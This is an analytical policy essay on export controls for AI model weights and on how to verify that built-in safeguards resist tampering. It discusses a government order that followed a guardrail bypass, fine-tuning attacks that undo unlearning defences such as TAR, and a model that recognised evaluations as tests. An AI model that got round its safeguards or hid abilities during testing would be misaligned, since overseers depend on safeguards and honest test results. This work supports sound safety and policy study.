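The regulations don't cover unclassified software or technology that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists posting on a public website as one way to meet this test. A developer that sends private weights to one customer abroad may therefore need a licence, while a developer that posts the same weights for everyone does not. The test doesn't depend on how dangerous the software is or how well its safeguards work, so the same exemption covers a published model that never learned a dangerous subject and a published copy that somebody has stripped of its refusals.

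The government has narrowed this exclusion before. The regulations still cover some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Model weights are a little like the gun files, because a computer can use them as they are. But a similar exception for weights would affect many more people, because a capable model, unlike a gun file, has many uses, and most of them are harmless.

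### The short life of ECCN 4E091

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control model weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, and required a licence to export them to any country. BIS worried about theft and diversion, and about models that could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons.

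The code applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it left out all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. BIS had judged that the benefits of publishing open weights outweighed the risks at the time.

A new open model could therefore free closed models from export controls. Suppose a company held a closed model with detailed knowledge of biological weapons. Its weights would no longer need a licence once a rival published a more powerful model, even if the rival's model lacked that knowledge.

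The same rule addressed both delay and tampering for weights that were supposed to stay secret. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) includes security guidelines for foreign data centres that wanted easier access to American chips. Operators had to detect and defeat tampering, and have either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

The guidelines even set a time limit for stealing weights through a network connection. If a connection's normal output was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the operator could provide access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a weight file of one terabyte, six months works out at about 63 kilobytes a second:

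10¹² bytes / 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

This standard specifies how long the delay must be, which nobody has done for model safeguards. But the guidelines exempt intentional publication, so a developer that posted the weights would not have been subject to the standard, even though a data centre that let the same weights leak out over five months would have failed it.

The rule never took full effect. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it. The entry stayed on the books for another 18 months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the announcement's legal status.

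BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091, the export control code for AI model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The changes the firm lists concern chips, data centres and chip factories, and none replaces that code.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different protections. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong guardrails against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer guardrails, to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

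Much of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic runs them on the service side, so it can retrain them at any time. It had also set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a margin for error.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026), Anthropic was threatened with criminal and civil penalties, and Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

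The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the administration, Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the concerns.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Before release, external testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours in total helping to examine the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

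Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that a group of leading security experts made the same argument.

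#### Was using the model an export?

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order was an "is informed" letter under a rule about military intelligence. That rule concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to the citizens of every foreign country.

A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 only sends questions and gets answers, without ever seeing the weights or the code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could reply that a foreign company might copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, but according to the essay, this possibility probably would not count as a release.

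The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weaker, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain or redistribute the software. The law therefore applies most clearly to private weights. Its application to hosted access is doubtful, and it does not apply to published weights, with a few exceptions.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria would end the restriction and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June a legal technology company sued to challenge the order.

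#### How the order ended

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted.

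Mythos 5, the version with weaker guardrails, came back first. Both versions had the same underlying abilities, but the government had approved the customers for Mythos 5. At this stage, the government evidently gave more credit to knowing who would use the model than to the guardrails on the public version.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

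It is less clear whether the new classifier was a condition for lifting the restrictions. Officials had told Anthropic that they would lift them once it had addressed their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for a story in Fortune (2026). That makes a stronger safeguard look like a practical requirement. But in his final letter, Lutnick cited promises about conduct, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Fortune reports that Lutnick publicly described the two weeks of work as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

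The new classifier probably helped end the dispute, along with the promises and the direct talks. But the public record contains no formal condition that the safeguard reach a stated strength, so another developer could not use the case to work out what would satisfy the department.

### What standard the order implied

The order of 12 June, read literally, implied that one known bypass, however narrow, was enough to take a model off the market. Anthropic argued that this standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. No open-weight model with ordinary refusal training could meet the standard either, since people have removed such training within minutes or hours.

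The government implied a more forgiving standard when it lifted the order. It accepted a safeguard that stopped one technique more than 99 per cent of the time, from a company that had promised to keep monitoring. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. It also keeps customer data for 30 days, so it can detect repeated failed attempts, close the account and retrain the classifier.

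A hosted guardrail can therefore be useful even if it fails fairly often, because each failed attack gives the provider a chance to respond. In June, Anthropic was rewarded for its ability to respond at least as much as for the strength of its guardrail. A developer that has published its weights can't respond in this way.

Neither reading sets a durability standard, which would specify how long a safeguard must withstand a given attacker with a given budget. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first two criteria.

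The scale suits hosted models, where a provider can usually close a bypass after learning of it. For open weights, it would also need a score for how long a bypass remains usable, and nearly all would remain usable indefinitely.

### A voluntary review without open weights

The June order was improvised, but the government was already working on a more regular process. An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to create a formal way of assessing the hacking abilities of AI models, with an August deadline. Meanwhile, the government was reviewing individual releases. At its request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners before the full launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

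Open-weight models from American companies are exempt from the new review, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026). The review is supposed to be voluntary. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check how it treats safeguards or whether an open-weight developer could ask for a review anyway.

Under the exemption, oddly, a company that keeps its model behind guardrails it can repair is asked to let the government test them, but a company that publishes a model with refusals anyone can remove is not. This made some sense when open models were much weaker than closed ones, but GLM-5.3's hacking results make capability a poor reason to exempt open weights as a group. The removal in November of ECCN 4E091, the only export code written for model weights, did not fill this gap.

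### Weapons built to resist being taken apart

Export policy has already considered how much effort it takes to defeat a protection, most directly in arms sales. The US Defense Department requires developers of weapons with critical technology to consider anti-tamper measures, meant to prevent or delay reverse engineering. These can include protective coatings, encrypted software and circuits that erase data when someone opens a component. Cryptographic modules certified under FIPS 140-3 have similar protections.

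The policy covers weapons for export as well as those that American forces use. A missile sold to an ally might be lost, captured, resold or taken apart by the buyer. In a 2004 report, the GAO described anti-tamper protection as a way to delay or discourage reverse engineering, and did not expect it to prevent exploitation completely. The delay gives the United States time to develop a newer weapon, or change the old one, before an opponent learns how to copy or counter it.

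This is close to crediting a removable protection for the delay it causes. The department also relates the strength of the protection to how critical the technology is and how exposed it will be, so a weapon going abroad may need stronger protection than one that stays on an American base. The detailed standards are not public, which makes sense for weapons but would make them hard for model developers to copy.

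As with safes, though, delay protects missiles much better than it protects published models. Someone who gets one missile has only one or a few chances to open it without triggering the protection, and a government that learns how a missile works usually keeps that knowledge to itself.

### Encryption weak enough to export

In the 1990s the US government also based export limits on the effort needed to defeat a protection, but it wanted that effort to be low because strong encryption abroad would have made it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export common software if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter.

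A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In January 1996 seven cryptographers, including Matt Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, estimated how long different attackers would need to find a key with specialised chips:

| Attacker | Budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
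|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hacker | $400 | 5 hours | 38 years |
| Small business | $10,000 | 12 minutes | 18 months |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

A regulator would want a table like this for model safeguards, naming each attacker and giving their budget and the time they would need. The table also shows what was wrong with the policy. A small business could break a 40-bit key, not just an intelligence agency, so the government could not weaken the protection against itself without also weakening it against criminals.

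The limit also went out of date quickly. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using idle computers. In late 1996 the government began allowing exports with 56-bit keys if companies planned to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. By 1998 a civil liberties group had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

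Publishing encryption software did not automatically free it from export controls. The guidance on published technology in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) did not apply to encryption software that the government had moved from its munitions list to the Commerce Department's list under an order of November 1996. Today's exception for encryption comes from this policy but is narrower. The history suggests that a government could write a similar exception for dangerous model weights, though any fixed figure in it would need regular revision.

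Key length had a large advantage over any measure of a model safeguard because anyone could calculate the number of possible keys exactly, which left the price of computing as the main uncertainty. The cheapest attack on a model safeguard may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

### Checking where chips are

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because governments can count them and they can't be copied. Current proposals would build protections into the chips.

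One proposal is for a chip to prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. Under the January 2025 rule, some data centre operators were already asked how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, for example by timing messages to nearby secure servers.

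The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for the most advanced chips before export. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Exporters would have to report credible signs that a chip had moved or been tampered with. In its November 2026 rule, BIS instead tried to counter smuggling by extending licence requirements to chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and by restricting data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

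Location checks also depend on a removable protection. If a smuggler extracted the secret key from a chip in China, a computer in Singapore could use it to answer the checks in the chip's place. The chip therefore needs hardware that resists tampering or makes it visible. If a chip stops answering, the exporter knows that something may be wrong, but a downloaded model gives no such warning.

Even a perfect location check would do little to protect a model's safeguards. A foreign company might find it harder to train a powerful model or run a very large one. But removing a safeguard usually takes far less computing than training the model, and attackers can legally rent or buy suitable chips in many countries.

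### What a licence could require

A licence condition on the durability of safeguards would work quite differently for weights sent to one customer than for weights posted publicly. Applying it to public posting would also require a change in the rules, because publication currently needs no licence.

| Possible condition | Weights sent to a named customer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test the safeguard against a stated attacker before release | Yes | Yes |
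| Choose who receives the weights | Yes | No |
| Require users to report tampering | Yes, by contract | Only users who choose to cooperate |
| Replace a safeguard that proves weak | Yes, if the customer must install updates | Only for users who choose to update |
| Reconsider when the licence expires | Yes | Too late to matter |

For published weights, nearly every useful measure has to be taken before release. A licence could require the developer to attack its own safeguard with a stated budget, test it with relevant documents supplied, and filter certain subjects out of the training data. It could also require a period of hosted access before the weights are published, so that defenders have time to prepare. After publication, it could require the developer to watch for copies with the safeguard removed and report them.

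The last row of the table matters because officials can be more generous with a permission they can withdraw than with a licence to publish. US export licences generally last four years, and in June Lutnick kept the right to change the terms for Mythos 5 at any time.

A licence also could not guarantee a protected period. A developer can show that a team with $10,000 failed to remove the safeguard in 400 hours, but cannot promise that nobody will remove it in the first month. Penalising the developer for any early removal would effectively ban most models, since no developer could control that risk. A licence condition based on the developer's testing and care would be easier to meet and enforce.

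Any such rule would probably face a court challenge. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the exclusion for published technology partly reflects the First Amendment's protection of access to information. A narrow rule for weights with a demonstrated dangerous capability would presumably be easier to defend than a general requirement to ask permission before publishing a model.

Foreign competition is the hardest limit. ECCN 4E091 would have covered some foreign models made with American chips, but it exempted them too if their developers published the weights. A new rule could cover the same models without the exemption, but the United States would have little power to make a developer in Beijing apply for a licence before publishing weights. If American developers had to meet a durability condition and capable Chinese models stayed available without one, attackers would download the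 Chinese models.

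## How to verify a durability claim independently

A release rule that credits durability needs a test that outsiders can trust. Developers benefit from good results, and even a careful, honest team can miss an important attack. The best-documented example is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). Its developers tested it at length and published the protected weights, so a second group could repeat the tests.

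### How TAR trains a model

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) first applied a form of unlearning to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, targeting a forbidden subject such as biological weapons. They then tried to make the unlearning harder to undo.

The second stage rehearses attacks. A program repeats these steps 750 times:

1. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
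2. It measures how confidently the attacked copy predicts text on the forbidden subject.
3. It adjusts the original model to make those predictions less confident after a similar attack, while keeping performance on harmless text about the same.

For biology, the program tries to make this sum as small as possible:

4*A* + *B*

Here *A* is the attacked copy's confidence on the forbidden subject, and *B* is how much worse the unattacked model has become on harmless text. A larger weight on *A* increases resistance but reduces general ability more.

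The choice of *A* made a large difference. An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's errors, but models trained that way produced enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack and then recovered. When the team measured confidence instead, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

### What the developers tested

The team attacked the biology version in 26 ways, and the chemistry and hacking versions in 24 ways each. The attacks varied in their data, settings and type of fine-tuning, and lasted 500 steps by default. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

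| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

This defence was far more resistant than any other in the comparison, but it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points.

A separate chart in the paper shows that results varied widely around the biology average. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model at 30 per cent or below. Four brought it back to 60 per cent or more, and the highest reached 68, almost as high as the undefended model. An attacker would use one of those four. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against one common, low-compute type of fine-tuning and against some settings not used in its training.

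### What the re-test found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the published biology weights and the developers' code to run three of the original attacks five times each, for 1,000 steps per run. Between runs they changed only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training data.

In the original results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third restored accuracy to about 45 per cent. Those figures were plausible, since they fell within the range of the re-test's runs. But for each attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60 per cent. Although the developers had reported their results accurately, an attacker could still have defeated the safeguard by trying again.

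Random variation in an attack's results favours the attacker, who can retry. If an attack works one time in three, a single test has a two-in-three chance of missing it, but someone who runs it five times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − (2/3)⁵).

Qi and colleagues then worked out why TAR had stopped some attacks and used that to design a new one, which consistently restored most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on text about biology that the developers had wanted the model to keep also brought back much of the forbidden knowledge, so TAR had probably hidden that knowledge rather than removed it.

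The question format also affected the scores. An earlier version of the protected weights scored at chance in the standard format. Even without tampering, the same version scored above 45 per cent when the team asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. The developers' second version fixed this problem but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

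A second defence, RepNoise, had similar trouble. Its developers reported that it still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples were enough to undo much of this resistance, and that about 75 per cent of the original test questions had appeared in the defence's training data.

TAR did defeat some attacks, and Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases. But the evidence did not support a claim as broad as the original, which Qi and colleagues describe as resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, tested against 28 attacks. The abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference claims only "hundreds of steps", and the paper lists 26 attacks. It also thanks five of the re-testers for useful discussions, so their work may have prompted the change.

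Someone who looks up the 2024 preprint by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues today can easily miss this history, because the preprint now has the same cautious wording as the conference version. People who read an earlier copy may still remember "thousands". A regulator that relies on a durability claim should record the date and version of both the paper and the weights.

### What a verifier needs

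Verifiers should test the final weights, because two versions of the same safeguard can fail in different ways, as two versions of TAR did. The test report should include a hash of the weights, so that anyone can check that the published model is the one the verifier attacked. If the developer worries about leaks, the verifier could work on the developer's machines, provided the developer can't block an attack or change the model partway through. Access to a chat service is not enough, because a verifier can't tamper with the weights by sending prompts.

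The verifier also has to be free to choose the attacks. In the early version of the TAR tests, 20 of the 28 biology attacks used the same data and the same basic method with different settings, so the long list had little variety. The attacks should also include tampering without training, which takes far fewer resources, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out.

A stated attack budget should include the number of runs as well as money and working hours. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully report that an attack failed without mentioning that the tester ran it only once. Qi and colleagues recommend repeating attacks with different random seeds and reporting the worst result. They cite the TL-15 safe rating as a model for stating which attacker a protection is meant to stop.

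Verifiers should get full documentation of the defence, even if the developer plans to keep it secret. Attackers can study the published weights for years, and one of them may discover how the safeguard works. A verifier has only weeks and should not have to spend them rediscovering what the developer already knows.

The developer and the verifier should agree before the test on what counts as failure. Otherwise, the developer could pick the question format with the lowest score afterwards, and a verifier keen to announce a successful attack could pick the one with the highest. The agreement should name several question formats and, as in TamperBench, require the attacked model to keep most of its general ability.

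An independent test should cover the whole attack, not just its last step. *TamperTest*, a public testing framework, monitors the model throughout fine-tuning and summarises the course of the attack in one number, which helps when comparing defences. For a release decision, the worst point in the attack matters more than that summary, because an attacker can save a copy of the model every hundred steps and keep whichever one works best.

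The verifier needs the right to publish its results. If a weak safeguard has an even chance of surviving any one test and the developer commissions five, the safeguard has a 97 per cent chance of surviving at least one. If the developer also controls publication, the public may see only the tests that the safeguard survived. A public register that lists every commissioned test before it starts would help.

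### What failed attacks prove

One successful attack is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard withstands a given budget. Failed attacks prove much less. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how large *p* could be before a run of failures became very unlikely, meaning a chance below 5 per cent. The answer is roughly:

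*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the "rule of three". The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If none of 30 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be one in ten. At that rate, a single attacker would probably fail, but at least one of 50 independent attackers would almost certainly succeed.

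More attempts would lower the limit, but they are expensive. At the earlier illustrative figure of $50,000 per attack by experienced engineers, 30 attempts would cost $1.5 million and 300 would cost $15 million. Few developers would pay that much to test one safeguard. They could easily afford 300 cheap automated attacks, but the results would measure how often those attacks succeed, not how often experienced engineers would.

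The attempts also have to be independent, but they rarely are, because people on the same team share tools, habits and blind spots. If the results of 30 attempts have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction counts them as about 8 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent. Three teams with different backgrounds could therefore be more informative than one team that makes three times as many attempts.

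However many attempts to remove a safeguard fail, they don't show that it would withstand attackers unlike those tested. If thirty students fail, we learn almost nothing about how specialists would do, and if thirty specialists fail in 2026, we learn little about how someone with a 2028 AI research assistant would do. A sound certificate would describe the people, tools and date of the test, and would not extend to better-equipped attackers.

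### How physical security organises testing

Makers of safes and cryptographic modules can't certify their own products. Under FIPS 140-3, a module's vendor hires a private laboratory that NIST has accredited after assessors checked its skills, procedures and independence. A laboratory may not test a module it helped to design. NIST and its Canadian partner agency review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate, so a lenient laboratory can't approve a product alone.

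Certificates also expire. A FIPS 140 certificate covers one exact version of a module and normally lasts five years. The module then moves to a historical list, and US federal agencies are not supposed to choose it for new systems. NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to that list in September 2026.

Safes remain under supervision after they pass a test. UL's inspectors visit factories without warning to check that the safes on the production line match the one that UL's testers attacked, and UL can withdraw the right to use its label. The General Services Administration goes further and keeps re-testing the design.

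For published weights, a hash check would replace the factory visits. Repeating the attack would matter much more, because the weights stay the same while attackers' tools improve. Five years would be much too long for a certificate based on tests with this year's assistants. Six months or a year would be more realistic, with an earlier re-test if someone publishes a new kind of attack.

Withdrawing a certificate can warn companies that use the model and stop the developer from claiming credit for the same safeguard in its next release. That gives developers a reason to care about a test result even after publication. But withdrawal can't recall the weights, so the first certificate has to be right more often than a certificate for a safe, because the owner of a weak safe can buy a better one.

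### Who pays

In both UL and FIPS testing, the manufacturer pays the laboratory. The laboratory therefore depends on the companies it judges, and a manufacturer that expects a harsh report can hire a different one. NIST's review reduces this problem, because a laboratory that submits poor reports risks losing its accreditation.

A fixed fee removes the laboratory's most direct incentive to pass a weak safeguard, since it earns the same whatever the result. But the laboratory may still want to please the developer to get another contract. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to choose the laboratory. The regulator could also send a random tenth of the safeguards to a second team, which would add about a tenth to the total cost and give the first team a good reason to test every safeguard thoroughly.

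A shortage of skilled people may be a bigger problem than money. The same few organisations already work for several developers. METR has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI and Thinking Machines. A strict rule against past ties to the industry could exclude almost everyone qualified to do the work.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

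Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Redactions can still remove much of the useful evidence. In November, METR published an assessment of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. A durability report would have the same problem, since its most informative part would be an account of how the attack worked.

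OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Both arrangements mainly concern models that the companies keep on their own servers, and neither is publicly known to have included a test of how long a built-in safeguard withstands tampering. They could still be a good starting point, because a verifier already working inside the company could attack the final weights before publication without taking a copy, if the agreement allowed fine-tuning.

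Thinking Machines Lab came closer to independent verification with its open-weight Inkling models, which four outside organisations tested before release. But the company lists its fine-tuning study separately from the outside tests, which suggests that it did the study itself. The study also looked for worst-case abilities, and such a study needn't measure the effort needed to reach them.

In the fourth arrangement, DeepSeek commissioned an assessment from Concordia AI. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) sets out unusually clear terms: Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. The assessment covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and compared the model with its predecessor and three rivals.

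In the published findings, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their prompts to get past its refusals. External guardrails, which downloaded copies lack, recovered between 18 and 47 points. The model also often recognised certain well-known tests as tests, which makes those results harder to interpret. Durability testers would need to check for this too, because a model that withholds dangerous knowledge during a test could appear to have lost it.

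Concordia AI ran its assessment through DeepSeek's API. Its published summary describes tests with and without guardrails, but no attempt to change the weights. The assessment therefore gives good evidence about how well the safeguards resist clever prompts, but almost none about fine-tuning.

A fixed fee doesn't remove every limit on Concordia AI's independence. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's new release policy refers to red-line categories from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. An evaluator that helped write a framework may overlook risks that the framework leaves out. This conflict is milder than testing its own product, but an accreditation scheme would need a rule for it. The European AI Office has begun to consider such rules and invited Concordia AI and 19 other organisations to a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators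 should be.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | Outside test of durability against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | No public sign of one |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreed scope for each | OpenAI can redact and request delays | No public sign of one |
| Outside testers at Thinking Machines | Early access to Inkling | Company published a summary | Apparently not, since the fine-tuning study was separate |
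| Concordia AI for DeepSeek | Requests through an interface | DeepSeek had no veto | None described |
| Qi and colleagues on TAR | Full public weights | None by the developers | Yes |

The only clear case of independent verification comes from academics, who didn't need permission because the model's weights were already public. This worked well for a research model with 8 billion parameters, but testing a dangerous model after its weights are public would be too late to influence the release.

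### Publishing a successful attack

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker and wait to publish the details until it has had time to release a fix. In *Security Stress Test*, its examination of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI notes that this compromise doesn't work for a model that is already public, because developers can't patch the copies people have downloaded.

Secrecy can also prevent independent verification. Qi and colleagues published their code as well as their results, and argued that the benefit to safety evaluation outweighed the risk. Other researchers could then check the work, see why two promising defences had failed and avoid the same mistakes. If the team had reported only that TAR was weak, TAR's developers could have disputed the result and nobody else could have settled the dispute.

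Publishing testing tools can also help attackers. The Safety Gap Toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues is open-source so that anyone can measure a model with its safeguards removed, but it must therefore include a working way to remove them. For ordinary refusals, this probably gives attackers little extra help, since free removal software is already popular. A working method against a filter that nobody has yet defeated on a capable model would help them much more.

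A reasonable compromise is to write two reports. The public one would give the hash of the weights, the testers' skills, the budget, the number and general kinds of attack, and the worst result. The restricted one would add the method and go to the developer, the regulator and a second accredited laboratory that could repeat the attack. The US government already handles techniques for breaking into its security cabinets this way. But developers who see only the public report might build on a defence that others already know is broken, so that report should at least name the type of safeguard that failed.

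Bounties can attract attackers that a laboratory wouldn't think to hire. A developer could offer a prize for removing a safeguard from a small, harmless model before using the same safeguard in a dangerous one. Offering the prize on the dangerous model would require giving strangers its weights, or at least letting them fine-tune it under supervision.

A prize may go unclaimed because it is too small, even if the safeguard can be beaten. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 and has a one-in-four chance of success. A $100,000 prize would return only $25,000 on average, so a sensible team would not try. The prize would have to exceed $200,000 to make the attempt worthwhile. Paying part of the cost of well-documented failed attempts would attract more attempts and let the developer count them, which is necessary for applying the rule of three.

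The conflict over whether to publish a successful attack method is least severe before the model is released. If a verifier defeats the safeguard then, the developer can still repair it, keep the model on its own servers or cancel the release. The method has to stay secret only while it would work on weights that somebody might publish, but after release it may have to stay secret indefinitely.

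## Rules that would give partial credit

A regulator with a verified durability result knows how much effort a safeguard withstood, but must still decide how much weight to give that result in the release decision. Five rules cover most of the options, and they can lead to different decisions about the same model even when everyone agrees on the test results.

### Five possible rules

#### No credit

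Under a no-credit rule, the regulator assesses every open-weight model as if it had no safeguard. The main reason for the rule, according to Casper and colleagues, is that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator that gave credit would be relying on a safeguard it expects to fail. The rule is also easy to apply, because the regulator doesn't have to estimate who will attack the model or when.

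But a worst-case test can block releases that would do more good than harm. If most of the danger came from casual users, and nobody with more skill shared a copy with the safeguard removed, the safeguard would prevent most of the harm, yet the regulator would give it no credit. Supporters can reply that the test already rewards the best safeguards, since knowledge that testers fail to restore doesn't count against the model. That does little for a developer whose safeguard holds for eight months and then fails.

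#### Safeguards required but never relied on

A regulator could also require every open-weight model to have safeguards, while still assessing it as if it had none. MacCarthy (2026) argues for the requirement in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, written in August in response to the apparent exclusion of open weights from the new federal review of AI models. MacCarthy's position is that a safeguard shouldn't be left out just because someone might remove it. This answers a common defense of such exemptions, that safety controls on open models are pointless because anyone can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy points out that people can also get around the protections on closed models, by fine-tuning them or by using their answers to train another model.

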